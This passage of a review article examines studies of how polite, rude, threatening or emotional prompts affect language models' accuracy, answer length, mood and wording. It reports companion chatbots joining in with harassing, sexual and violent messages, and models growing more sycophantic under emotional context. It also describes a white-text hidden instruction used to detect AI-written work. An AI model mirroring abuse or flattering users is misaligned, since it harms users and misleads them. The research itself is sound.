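| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o scored 0.2 percentage points higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, a difference of about one question in 570. The original finding therefore did not replicate on the same model. Only the threats did noticeably worse than neutral wording, by two points.

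Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when threatened and worst with neutral prompts, but the difference was only 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions. The paper reports it as significant (p = 0.004), again based on tests on the ten runs. A test on individual questions might not find it significant, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. If the model got eight questions right only when threatened and none right only with the neutral prompt, p would be 0.008. If those counts were 20 and 12, p would be about 0.2.

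The results for the other two models are much firmer. GPT-5-nano scored 11.1 points lower under threats, a net loss of about 63 questions. It had got about 100 questions wrong with neutral prompts, so at most about 100 answers could have changed from wrong to right under threats. In that case about 163 would have changed from right to wrong, and p would still be around 0.0001. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose answers didn't vary between runs, Dobariya and Kumar did use McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons. Compared with neutral wording, the model scored 10.4 points lower with flattery, 6.7 lower with threats and 3.9 lower with very rude prompts, all significant differences. The smaller differences for polite, very polite and rude prompts were not significant.

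Some prefixes can substantially hurt some models' performance, but it isn't clear that tone is the reason. The flattering and threatening prefixes are the longest, at several sentences each, and they make odd claims about the model's wisdom or its imminent death. A long, irrelevant prefix in a neutral tone might do the same harm. Refusals might also explain the effect, as with Llama 2.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also appeared far more sensitive to tone in some subjects than in others. In professional law, formal logic and three high-school subjects, its accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points between tones. Each subject had only ten questions, so a difference of that size is about two questions, and Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that such small groups can support only weak conclusions.

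### Tests by other groups

*Does Tone Change the Answer?*, published in December 2025, handled the statistics better. Its five researchers borrowed one very polite and one very rude prefix from the Penn State experiment and applied them to 1,446 questions in six subjects. They also ran everything ten times, but they first averaged the runs for each question and then calculated how much the effect of tone varied between questions:

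95% interval = average difference ± t × (spread of the differences ÷ √number of questions)

Here *t* is close to 2. Running each question more times makes its score more precise, but only adding questions increases the number under the square root.

Six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones gave 54 comparisons, of which four were significant. Chance alone would produce two or three. In three of the four, very rude prompts did worse than neutral ones, by 1.9 to 3.2 points. In the other, very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones. The strongest evidence comes from Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the pooled humanities questions, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.1. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model used in the Penn State study, also scored a little over a point lower with very rude prompts than with neutral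 ones, but the difference was not significant.

The paper concludes that tone matters more in the humanities, where questions call for interpretation. Sample size is another possible explanation. The humanities set had 1,015 questions and the science set 431, so a real effect was easier to detect in the humanities. For GPT-4o mini, the drop from neutral to very rude prompts was slightly larger in science (1.4 points) than in the humanities (1.1 points).

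Earlier that year, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller change of tone in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School. Their polite prompt began "Please answer the following question" and their commanding one "I order you to answer the following question". They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very hard science questions, and asked every question 100 times with each prompt. They counted the questions that each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, and more than half of the time.

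Only one of these six comparisons between "please" and "I order you" was significant. With "please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right more than half of the time was 6.6 percentage points higher (p = 0.006). On the same measure, GPT-4o did 4.0 points better with "I order you", but the difference was not significant (p = 0.065). Format mattered more than tone. When Meincke and colleagues removed a sentence that told the model how to lay out its answer, the share of questions it got right every time fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.

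On individual questions, however, the two prompts could produce very different results. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points in one direction on one question, and by 63 points in the other direction on another. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 tries per prompt, differences that large can't be luck. Over the whole test, the differences between the prompts nearly cancel out. A few such questions are enough to move the score on a 50-question test by several points, which could explain why it finds an effect that a longer test doesn't. The model may not be reacting to courtesy, though, since any small change of wording might change the results on the same questions. Testing this would require comparing two prompts that differ in wording but are equally polite.

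Research on emotional prompts has gone through a similar cycle. *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds an emotional phrase to the request, and reported significant improvements in performance, truthfulness and informativeness. But the best phrase on one set of tasks was not the best on another, and on the first set the gap between the best and worst phrases was about 6%.

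Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested the idea more broadly, with three open models on six benchmarks. They began each prompt with a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its level without the sentence, especially in mathematics and medicine, and varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had only slightly more effect than "I am angry". Sentences written by four graduate students led to the same conclusions as sentences written by GPT-4o, although this check used only 219 questions and one model.

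Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to pick the most helpful of the six emotions for each question. They recorded which emotional versions of the training questions a model answered correctly, and trained the network to predict this from the question's meaning. On new questions, its choices gave more reliable gains than the six fixed emotions did on average. This hints that the effect on a given question is partly predictable, which is interesting given the Wharton results, but always using the single best emotion would also beat that average. The network also chose only among emotional sentences. If it did as well with six unemotional ones, the gains would come from varying the wording rather than from emotion.

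### The routing conjecture

To explain why one model does better under threats and another much worse, Dobariya and Kumar propose that tone affects how much effort a model puts into a question. They start from two features of the Gemini 2.5 models. Each token passes through only some of the model's parts (a mixture-of-experts design), and a thinking budget limits how much hidden reasoning the model can write before it answers. They suggest that something like a router selects a mode based partly on the prompt's tone. A threat might switch Gemini 2.5 Flash into a deep-thinking mode, while a plain question gets a fast one. In GPT-5-nano, a threat might set off safety checks that use up effort the question needed.

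The researchers call these modes speculative and say that outsiders can hardly check them in closed models. Their one piece of direct evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. This is weak support, because response times also depend on the length of the reply and how busy the servers are.

The conjecture also confuses mixture-of-experts routing with the control of reasoning length. Routing determines which parts of the model process a token, but doesn't by itself determine how long the model reasons. The framework could also fit almost any result, because it assigns each model its own reaction to threats, chosen after the results were known.

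One testable version of the conjecture is that threats help Gemini 2.5 Flash by lengthening its hidden reasoning. If so, the benefit should vanish when hidden reasoning is off. Dobariya and Kumar turned it off in their next study, and threats went from scoring 1.3 points above neutral prompts to 1.6 points below. This fits the conjecture, but they also changed all the prefixes and asked for visible reasoning, so the reversal could have other causes.

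### Answer length and the 44.3% figure

That study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (July 2026), looked at cost. Companies that build on a commercial model pay by the token, and most of the computation goes into the tokens the model writes, because it has to run again for each one. This is also why thanking a chatbot uses energy, which *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measured on open models. The thank-you is short, but the model writes a reply, and larger models tend to write longer ones.

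Kumar and Dobariya again used 570 MMLU questions and seven tones, but this time they told the models to reason step by step before answering. They also wrote new prefixes of similar length, 18 to 25 words each.

| Model | Accuracy across tones | Shortest answers (tokens) | Longest answers (tokens) | Longest compared with shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8–89.0% | 223 (rude) | 291 (sycophantic) | +30% |
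| GPT-5-nano | 86.2–87.0% | 1,199 (rude) | 1,379 (very polite) | +15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7–90.1% | 725 (rude) | 942 (threatening) | +30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 85.3–88.3% | 1,222 (neutral) | 2,195 (polite) | +80% |

Accuracy varied by three points at most, without the large losses seen on the earlier exam. GPT-5-nano scored half a point higher with threats than with neutral prompts, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 10.4 on the earlier exam. Either the chance to reason protected the models or the new prefixes did less harm, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4o was most accurate with rude prompts and least accurate with neutral ones, although it had done best with neutral prompts on the earlier exam.

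The figure that reached the press was that tone changed output length by up to 44.3%. It comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it expresses the difference as a share of the longest condition:

(2,195 − 1,222) ÷ 2,195 = 44.3%

Polite prompts made the answers 80% longer than the neutral prompt did, and the neutral prompt is the more natural baseline. The headline figure therefore understates the change for this model, but that change is also by far the largest of the four.

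Averages may be misleading here, because a few extremely long answers can dominate them. The run-by-run results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that this happened. With very rude prompts, five runs averaged between 726 and 756 tokens per answer, and the other five between 842 and 873. The two groups differ by about 118 tokens per answer, or about 67,000 tokens over 570 questions. A single answer of that length would account for the gap. The model probably got stuck on one question in half of the runs and kept writing until it reached a limit. Several other tones show similar jumps. If Flash Lite does the same, eight or nine runaway answers would produce the whole difference between its neutral and polite prompts. The median length would show whether they did, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it.

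GPT-4o's averages were steadier. Rude prompts produced between 218 and 235 tokens in every run, and neutral ones between 268 and 278, so the difference is real, but the wording of the prefixes largely explains it. The rude prefix told the model not to "give any extra text", the very rude one demanded an answer "without any useless commentary", and the threatening one demanded an answer "instantly", while the polite prefix asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully". Even the neutral prefix encouraged a short answer by asking for "the single letter" of the correct option. This wording competed with the standing instruction to reason step by step, and a model that follows instructions would write less for the rude user even if rudeness itself had no effect on it.

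Only the very polite and sycophantic prefixes contain no request for brevity, speed or care. Average answer length differs by less than 4% between the two in all four models. But both prefixes are warm, and every hostile prefix includes such a request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of asking for brevity.

Some of the errors suggest how a demand for brevity can hurt accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya examined 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one. In about 20 of them, the model given the rude prefix chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. One question asks what angle maximizes the range of a cannon fired from a moving truck. With the rude prefix, the model dismissed the truck's speed and gave the textbook answer of 45 degrees. With the neutral prefix, it compared the ranges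 and correctly chose 49 degrees, in an answer of more than 10,000 tokens.

These cases all favor the neutral prefix. The totals imply that eight other questions favored the rude one, so the comparison is 25 against 8. McNemar's test gives p = 0.005. That would be good evidence if this were the only comparison, but the evidence is weaker because this is the largest of 21 possible differences between seven tones. Also, in one of the published examples, the rude prompt arguably got the better answer. The question had lost part of its text and consisted of the words "Cultural homogenization" and four lists of numbers. With the rude prefix, the model replied that it couldn't determine the answer, which counted as wrong. With the neutral prefix, it made up statements to fit the numbers and happened to choose the right list.

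### Separating rudeness from brevity

*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* comes closer to isolating courtesy. Its researchers took real first messages to ChatGPT and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each one with the opposite level of politeness, changing as little else as possible. They kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five tokens. A typical rewrite turned "Can you please find me" into "Find me", which changed the tone without adding a request for brevity. Polite prompts got answers about 14 tokens shorter, a difference of only 3% of an average answer and in the opposite direction from the July study.

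The human raters saw no difference in quality, although they judged answers to only 20 pairs of prompts. The paper estimates that impolite prompts could earn OpenAI up to $11 million a month, but that is the difference between every request being polite and none being polite. The non-polite prompts were plain rather than rude, so the study measures the effect of "please" but doesn't test insults.

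In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) first studied 30 conversations in which people cooked a recipe with the help of a chat assistant. More than half were what they call hyper-efficient, typing little more than "next". They then had language models play five types of user, including an impolite one, in 18,000 simulated conversations with three open models. Impolite users got wordy answers, with up to 48% fewer pieces of information per unit of energy than polite users. This contradicts the idea that rudeness saves money. Users who sought engagement got the longest replies, up to 90% longer than those for hyper-efficient users. But these users also ask more questions, so much of the extra length may come from answering them.

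The most direct attempt to separate the effect of tone from that of an instruction to be brief is *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026), a post on Arize's company blog. In October 2026, Bennett tested the two factors separately, using polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. Much of the apparent saving from rudeness disappeared. Arize sells software for testing AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that prompts need testing. Still, the result fits the wording of the July prefixes, and anyone with access to the models could repeat the test cheaply. If the result holds, users who want short answers can ask for them politely.

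Bennett's test is also the most recent. The Penn State, Wharton and Harvard (Zhao and colleagues) experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, most users can no longer get GPT-4o. In their first paper, Dobariya and Kumar suggested that more advanced models might respond to the content of a question regardless of its tone. Their later results support this only in part. On the 570-question exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than Flash Lite and much less sensitive to tone, but GPT-5-nano, which is newer than GPT-4o and about as accurate, was over five times as sensitive to tone as GPT-4o.

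## Warm, neutral and angry users: whether the answer takes on their mood

Tone has only a small effect on the exam scores of most recent models, but an answer that is just an option letter can't show whether the model took on the user's mood. In ordinary conversation, a model could meet anger with an angry reply (mirroring) or with a calmer or more cheerful one (counterbalancing). Some studies seem to support mirroring and others counterbalancing, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

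### Fifty-two questions in three framings

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, reports counterbalancing. Bardol put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative framing. For one question, these were:

- Neutral: "Does coffee improve concentration?"
- Positive: "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?"
- Negative: "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?"

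GPT-4 answered each of the 156 prompts once and then rated its own answer as positive, neutral or negative. The percentages in the paper correspond to the counts in the first three rows here:

| Framing | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Neutral | 8 | 38 | 6 |
| Negative, as published | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Negative, as the totals imply | 10 | 28 | 14 |

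Bardol concludes that GPT-4 answers negative prompts in a neutral or positive tone (an "emotional rebound") and hardly ever gives a negative answer to neutral or positive prompts (a "tone floor").

The rebound depends on the table's row for negative prompts, which is probably wrong. In the text, 14 of the 52 answers to negative prompts are negative, but in the table only six are. The paper's totals for all 156 answers are 44 positive, 91 neutral and 21 negative, while the table adds up to 52, 91 and 13. Moving eight answers in the negative row from positive to negative fixes both problems. The abstract also mistakenly gives the shares for all the prompts together (about 14% negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive) as the shares for negative prompts.

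With the corrected row, the rebound disappears. Negative framings got 14 negative answers, compared with 6 for neutral framings, while the number of positive answers was about the same. Positive framings had a much larger effect, raising the number of positive answers from 8 to 26. GPT-4's answers therefore moved towards the user's framing in both directions, but more for confident claims than for doubts.

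The framings in this experiment express opinions rather than moods. A person could cheerfully call a claim about coffee either "obvious" or "dubious", and one of the positive framings, "Isn't it obvious that justice is tougher for people from minorities?", is not upbeat. The rating doesn't measure mood either. Bardol asked GPT-4 whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position, so a warm "no" would count as negative. The experiment is therefore closer to the sycophancy tests in which Yao and colleagues placed a claim in the prompt.

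The ratings are also ambiguous for negative framings. If a user calls the claim about coffee dubious and the model agrees, its answer affirms the user but is negative about coffee, so either label would be reasonable. GPT-4's confidence scores were lower for its negative ratings (0.72 on average) than for its positive ones (0.88). Bardol takes this as a sign that the model is reluctant to be negative, but ambiguous labels would also lower the scores.

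Bardol's other main claim is that tone stops mattering on sensitive topics such as justice, drugs and politics. These are the shares of answers on those topics:

| Framing | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Neutral | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Negative | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The share of negative answers ranges from zero to two thirds depending on the framing, which is the opposite of what Bardol claims. These figures also support the correction to the first table. If the 45 sensitive prompts the paper mentions are 15 questions in three framings, 67% is ten negative answers, which is more than the six in the published row but fits within 14.

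To support the claim, Bardol calculates a distance between sets of answers: the square root of the summed squared differences between their shares. The paper gives 0.53 for positive against negative framings on sensitive topics, and 1.43 on everyday ones. But the sensitive-topic percentages give

√(0.40² + 0.27² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.83

and no two sets of shares can be further apart than √2, or about 1.41. The published distances must come from a different calculation, so they can't rescue the claim.

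A few of the printed examples do show stable answers. GPT-4 answered in all three framings that AI can't replace teachers. But this may be because the model was confident of the answer rather than because the topic is sensitive.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) isolates mood better because the model always gets the same final message. In some conditions, the developer's instructions describe the user's recent emotional state, and in others the user mentions it in an earlier turn. The emotions include optimism and contentment, to check whether negative moods have a special effect. Emotional context made the models more sycophantic, so a user's mood can affect how much a model agrees even when the question stays the same. However, agreeing more with a user is different from taking on their mood.

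### Praise, blame and anger

In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people to direct their emotions at the model itself. In July 2025, the researchers recruited 200 employed Americans with supervisory duties through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. The participants imagined that they worked in public relations for a toy company whose product had caused health complaints. They asked GPT-4o for a public statement of about 400 words, then twice asked it to improve the statement.

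The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. One praised the model and encouraged it to feel proud, another blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, a third expressed anger, and the control group stayed neutral. Participants wrote their own messages after reading a definition and an example of the emotion. Four raters scored how much the statement had improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially):

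| Group | Average improvement | p-value against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.007 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.036 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.257 |
| Neutral | 2.84 | |

These averages come from 131 people, fewer than the 148 the researchers had calculated they needed. They excluded 64 participants who hadn't asked for the statement as instructed.

The overall difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.007), but the comparisons with neutral treat each person's two revisions as if they came from two people. This overstates the evidence if one person's revisions tend to get similar scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, for example, the test statistic would shrink by a factor of √1.5, from 3.28 to about 2.7 for praise and from 2.72 to about 2.2 for anger. With four groups, a comparison needs a statistic of about 2.6 to be significant, so only the comparison for praise would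 remain significant. The paper doesn't report the actual correlation.

The raters were blind to the hypotheses and the group assignments, but they also checked whether each participant had expressed the right emotion, which would have been hard to do without working out the groups. A rater who expected praise to help might then have given the praise group's revisions higher scores.

Pride and anger both went with more improvement, so the effect, if it is real, doesn't show that the model works harder for nicer people. Emotional users may have given more useful feedback. Somebody who has to be angry about a press statement will probably look for faults in it, and somebody who has to praise it will mention what is good. The researchers controlled for message length but not content. They also didn't score the mood of the replies, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o answered anger with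 anger.

The second task was an ethical dilemma. Warning all the customers might destroy the company and 200 jobs, while silence would endanger the public. GPT-4o itself scored the replies on how strongly they emphasised public safety and the company's interests. The overall tests narrowly missed significance for both (p = 0.053 and p = 0.056), and the paper gives three different accounts of the result:

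- According to the results section, anger reduced the emphasis on public safety, and blame reduced the emphasis on the company.
- According to the abstract, anger reduced the emphasis on the company, and blame increased the emphasis on the public.
- The discussion agrees with the abstract about anger, but links the stronger emphasis on ethics to praise.

Some replies must also have received scores below 1, the bottom of the 1-to-5 scale. For the company's interests, the blame group has an average of 1.08 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.99. If every score were between 1 and 5, an average that low would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.6. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether anger changes a model's ethical advice.

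The last task tested the users by asking them to write, without AI, an email to a subordinate who had admitted to forgetting a testing step. To detect AI use, Bernays and colleagues hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded the 19 emails that contained it. On five-point scales, people who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than people who had praised it (2.08 versus 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 versus 1.61).

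The reported differences are all between blame and praise, so blaming may have made people harsher, or praising may have made them gentler. The tasks were also very similar. Participants who had just been told to shame a chatbot for poor work then had to respond to a person's poor work, and some may have continued in the same role. A single session can't show whether people who swear at chatbots of their own accord become ruder to colleagues.

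### Companion chatbots on Reddit

The best-known evidence for mirroring comes from companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected images that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar products had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Of the 107,033 images, 39,554 contained screenshots of chatbot conversations. A vision model transcribed these into some 216,000 turns, with about 90% accuracy. The median excerpt was five turns long.

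A classifier trained on Reddit comments then gave each turn a score between 0 and 1 for each of eight emotions. Chu and colleagues paired every user message with the reply that came directly after it, and fitted a line for each emotion:

score of reply = starting level for that conversation + slope × score of user's message

A slope of 0 would mean that the user's emotion makes no difference to the reply, and a slope of 1 that the reply's score rises as much as the user's. The starting level varies between conversations, which allows for some being gloomier than others throughout. The researchers also compared the average emotion of chatbots and users over whole conversations:

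| Emotion | Slope | Chatbot's average compared with the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No significant difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No significant difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No significant difference |

All the slopes are positive and statistically significant, so the replies do follow the user's emotion, but only weakly. If the anger score of a user's message goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the reply's anger score rises by only 0.09 on average. For joy, the same change raises the reply's score by 0.27. Classifier errors would make the measured slopes smaller than the true ones, but the chatbots' replies were also less angry than the users' messages overall.

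This makes the paper's claim that chatbots "amplify" emotion odd. The claim comes from another test, which looked at the first message in each conversation that scored above 0.5 for some emotion. The reply usually scored higher for that emotion than the chatbots' average. But a chatbot that normally scores 0.03 for anger could score 0.12 after a user's message that scores 0.8. Its reply would be angrier than usual but still much less angry than the user's message. To show amplification, the reply would have to score higher than the user's message. Even that comparison would be rough, because the scores are the classifier's confidence that an emotion is present and don't directly measure its strength.

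Another test is also less informative than it looks. The researchers treated the eight scores of each turn as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the user's and the chatbot's vectors, which averaged 0.46. They tested this average against zero, but the scores are never negative, so even unrelated messages would have a positive average. A better test compared real conversations with randomly paired ones and found that the emotions of real partners moved together more closely.

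The evidence that companion chatbots join in with abuse is stronger. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify chatbots' replies to extreme messages. It classified the chatbots as playing along with about 45% of the harassing messages and 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent ones. Its labels matched human annotators' labels only 61% of the time, so the exact figures are doubtful. In one example, a user swears at the chatbot and its reply is a scream of rage.

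Chu and colleagues say that users overwhelmingly start exchanges involving harassment, but their counts are more mixed. They recorded when each side first crossed the threshold for harassment in a conversation. At the first turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots did so, but over the first four turns, the totals were 1,947 users and 2,339 chatbots. Chatbots wrote slightly more of the turns, which partly explains their higher total. Some of the aggression may also have come from the characters the chatbots were playing, since a chatbot playing a villain can be unpleasant even when the user isn't rude.

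The sampling method could also exaggerate mirroring, because people share screenshots that they find funny, touching or shocking. They are less likely to post a chatbot politely changing the subject than one screaming back. If users mostly post conversations in which both sides are extreme, the two sides' emotions will be correlated in the sample even if they are much less correlated in ordinary use. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample overrepresents extreme conversations. The products are also from 2022 and 2023, so the figures may not apply to current companions.

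### Swearing and unsolved problems

Ordinary assistants also get a lot of abuse. In November 2026, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The figure comes from the analytics company Searchable. *Are You Mean To Your AI Chatbot?* (NEWStalk 870, 2026), from a radio station in Washington State, quotes Searchable's results in more detail. In the past year, 33% of users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words Americans sent to the chatbots were derogatory.

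Searchable's data consist of 8 million messages that users shared voluntarily from September 2025 to September 2026, according to *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a news report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. People who agree to share their messages may not be typical. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by another company, Tidio, in which most people admitted swearing at a chatbot at least once. But "at least once" covers a longer period than the one year in Searchable's data.

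Searchable also looked at what happened after users complained. 24 Канал quotes two of the company's staff on the outcomes:

| By the end of the conversation | Complaints with swearing | Calm, clear corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31% | 41% |
| Not fixed | 35% | 24% |

About a third of each group falls into neither category. The Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) gives success rates of 24% with insults and 35% without. These are the two "not fixed" figures, swapped between the groups, so the report probably mislabels them as success rates.

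The figures can't show whether swearing makes a chatbot less likely to fix the problem, because users don't swear at random. According to 葉, 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused or lectured the user. Somebody who has had three wrong answers in a row is more likely to swear than somebody who has had one, and is also more likely to have a problem that the model can't solve.

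The difference in difficulty wouldn't need to be extreme to explain the result. Suppose chatbots fix 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 70% of the calm corrections concern easy problems, the chatbots will fix 41% of them:

0.70 × 50% + 0.30 × 20% = 41%

If only 37% of the profane complaints concern easy problems, the same calculation gives 31%. This reproduces Searchable's gap without assuming that swearing has any effect.

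Long, repeated attempts are also a sign of trouble. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), where people shared their conversations and said how they had turned out, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those with a single message. Yet many people put up with problems calmly. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found some friction or misunderstanding in half of them. If friction is that common and swearing is much rarer, the complaints that include swearing probably come from some of the worst cases.

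The calm corrections in Searchable's comparison were also clear. A model can act on "the total in row 4 is wrong" but not on a bare insult. According to NEWStalk 870, Searchable advises users to say exactly what went wrong and skip any preamble, polite or rude. That is good advice even if swearing is harmless. In the Zurich experiment, where chance decided who got angry and everyone had the same task, angry users got at least as much improvement as neutral ones. A fair test of swearing would take real conversations at the point where the user complains and send the same correction with and without a swear word.

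### Why some replies mirror and others counterbalance

Part of the conflict depends on what the replies are compared with. With a slope of 0.113, the companion chatbots' replies get a little angrier when the user does, but remain much calmer than the user. This is mirroring when compared with the chatbot's usual mood, and damping when compared with the user's. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) describes something similar on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Negative posts there attracted more replies than neutral ones, but those replies were much more often neutral than negative. Negative replies could still have been more common than after neutral posts, so this alone doesn't rule out mirroring. But discussions also became more neutral as they went on, which points to damping.

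Classifiers can also misclassify sympathy as mirroring. A classifier may well score "I'm so sorry, that sounds heartbreaking" as sad, even though it is a comforting reply to a sad message. This could be one reason the companion chatbots scored higher than their users for sadness. Copying a user's vocabulary is a separate effect, since a model can reuse someone's words without taking on their mood.

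The product matters too. A companion that plays a jealous partner is working as intended when it responds to anger with anger, but an office assistant that did the same would be faulty. These products also differ in their standing instructions, training and users, and nobody in these studies sent the same messages to both kinds. Topic probably matters as well, as it did for accuracy in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A question about coffee calls for less emotion than a message about a breakup.

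Post-training is the usual explanation for cheerful replies. Bardol suggests that human raters reward comforting answers, and Chu and colleagues attribute the emotional attunement of companions to the same kind of training. Post-training would then explain both counterbalancing and mirroring. It could do both if raters like replies that share their joy and soothe their anger, and the larger slopes for joy and love fit this explanation. But neither study tested a base model. Post-training also doesn't always produce even-tempered replies. *Gemma Needs Help* documents replies full of frustration from an instruct model after users repeatedly rejected its answers.

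An experiment could separate these explanations by sending the same request in several moods, with no opinion attached, to a base model and its instruct version. It could test the instruct version with a companion's instructions and then with an assistant's. If the instruct version mirrored anger only with the companion's instructions, the cause would be the context. If the base model mirrored anger and the instruct version didn't under either set of instructions, post-training would be the better explanation.

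## Copying the user's wording in real ChatGPT conversations

People in conversation pick up each other's words, sentence patterns and even accents, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this linguistic accommodation, or convergence when one speaker becomes more like the other. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes two experiments that show convergence. In one, partners in a maze game settled on a common way of describing locations. In the other, after a partner repeatedly called a doctor "the white coat", speakers described a lawyer in a new picture as "wearing a tie". They had copied the partner's habit of describing people by their clothes without repeating the partner's words.

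*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) gives two explanations. The first is social. Speakers talk more like people they want to be close to, and sometimes less like others. The second is priming, in which hearing a word or sentence pattern makes it easier to produce soon afterwards. Only priming could apply directly to a language model, because a model has no social position to protect.

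### The convergence score

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured convergence in WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. The sample has up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages, with two to ten messages from each side. The measure uses yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a negation ("not", "never"). For a feature *t*, the convergence of speaker B towards speaker A is:

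Conv(B → A, t) = P(B uses t | A just used t) − P(B uses t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 out of 1,000 user messages contain a negation. The model uses one in 500 of its 1,000 replies, including 280 of the 400 replies to messages with a negation:

Conv = 280/400 − 500/1,000 = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

A score of zero would mean that the user's negations don't affect how often the model uses them. A negative score would mean that the model uses fewer negations after the user has used one.

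Blevins calculated the score for nine classes of function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) and for 100 common nouns. For comparison, she used two collections of written English conversations between people: DailyDialog, which covers everyday topics, and a technical support channel for the Ubuntu operating system.

| Speaker (English) | Function words, average | Negation | Nouns |
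|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| ChatGPT's users | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT scores about twice as high as its users for function words and three times as high for nouns. The users score about the same as people talking to other people, except on negation, where none of the human baselines differs significantly from zero. Blevins concludes that people accommodate ChatGPT much as they would another person, while ChatGPT "overconverges" to them.

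The model also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages. Its average for function words ranged from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. The Italian average is high largely because it covers only five classes of words and one of them, quantifiers such as "many" and "some", scored .337.

### The effects of message length and subject matter

These scores depend on how often the other speaker uses a feature as well as on how strongly a speaker responds to it. Some algebra makes this visible:

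Conv = (1 − P(A uses t)) × (P(B uses t | A just used t) − P(B uses t | A did not))

The second factor is B's responsiveness. The first factor reduces its contribution when A uses the feature in most messages, as is usual when A's messages are long. ChatGPT's messages are long compared with its users'. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, the median reply had 271 tokens and the median user message had 18.

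Suppose that users include some class of words in 40% of their messages and the model in 80% of its replies, and that each is 25 percentage points more likely to use it just after the other has. The model's score is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is three times the users' score of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, even though both are equally responsive.

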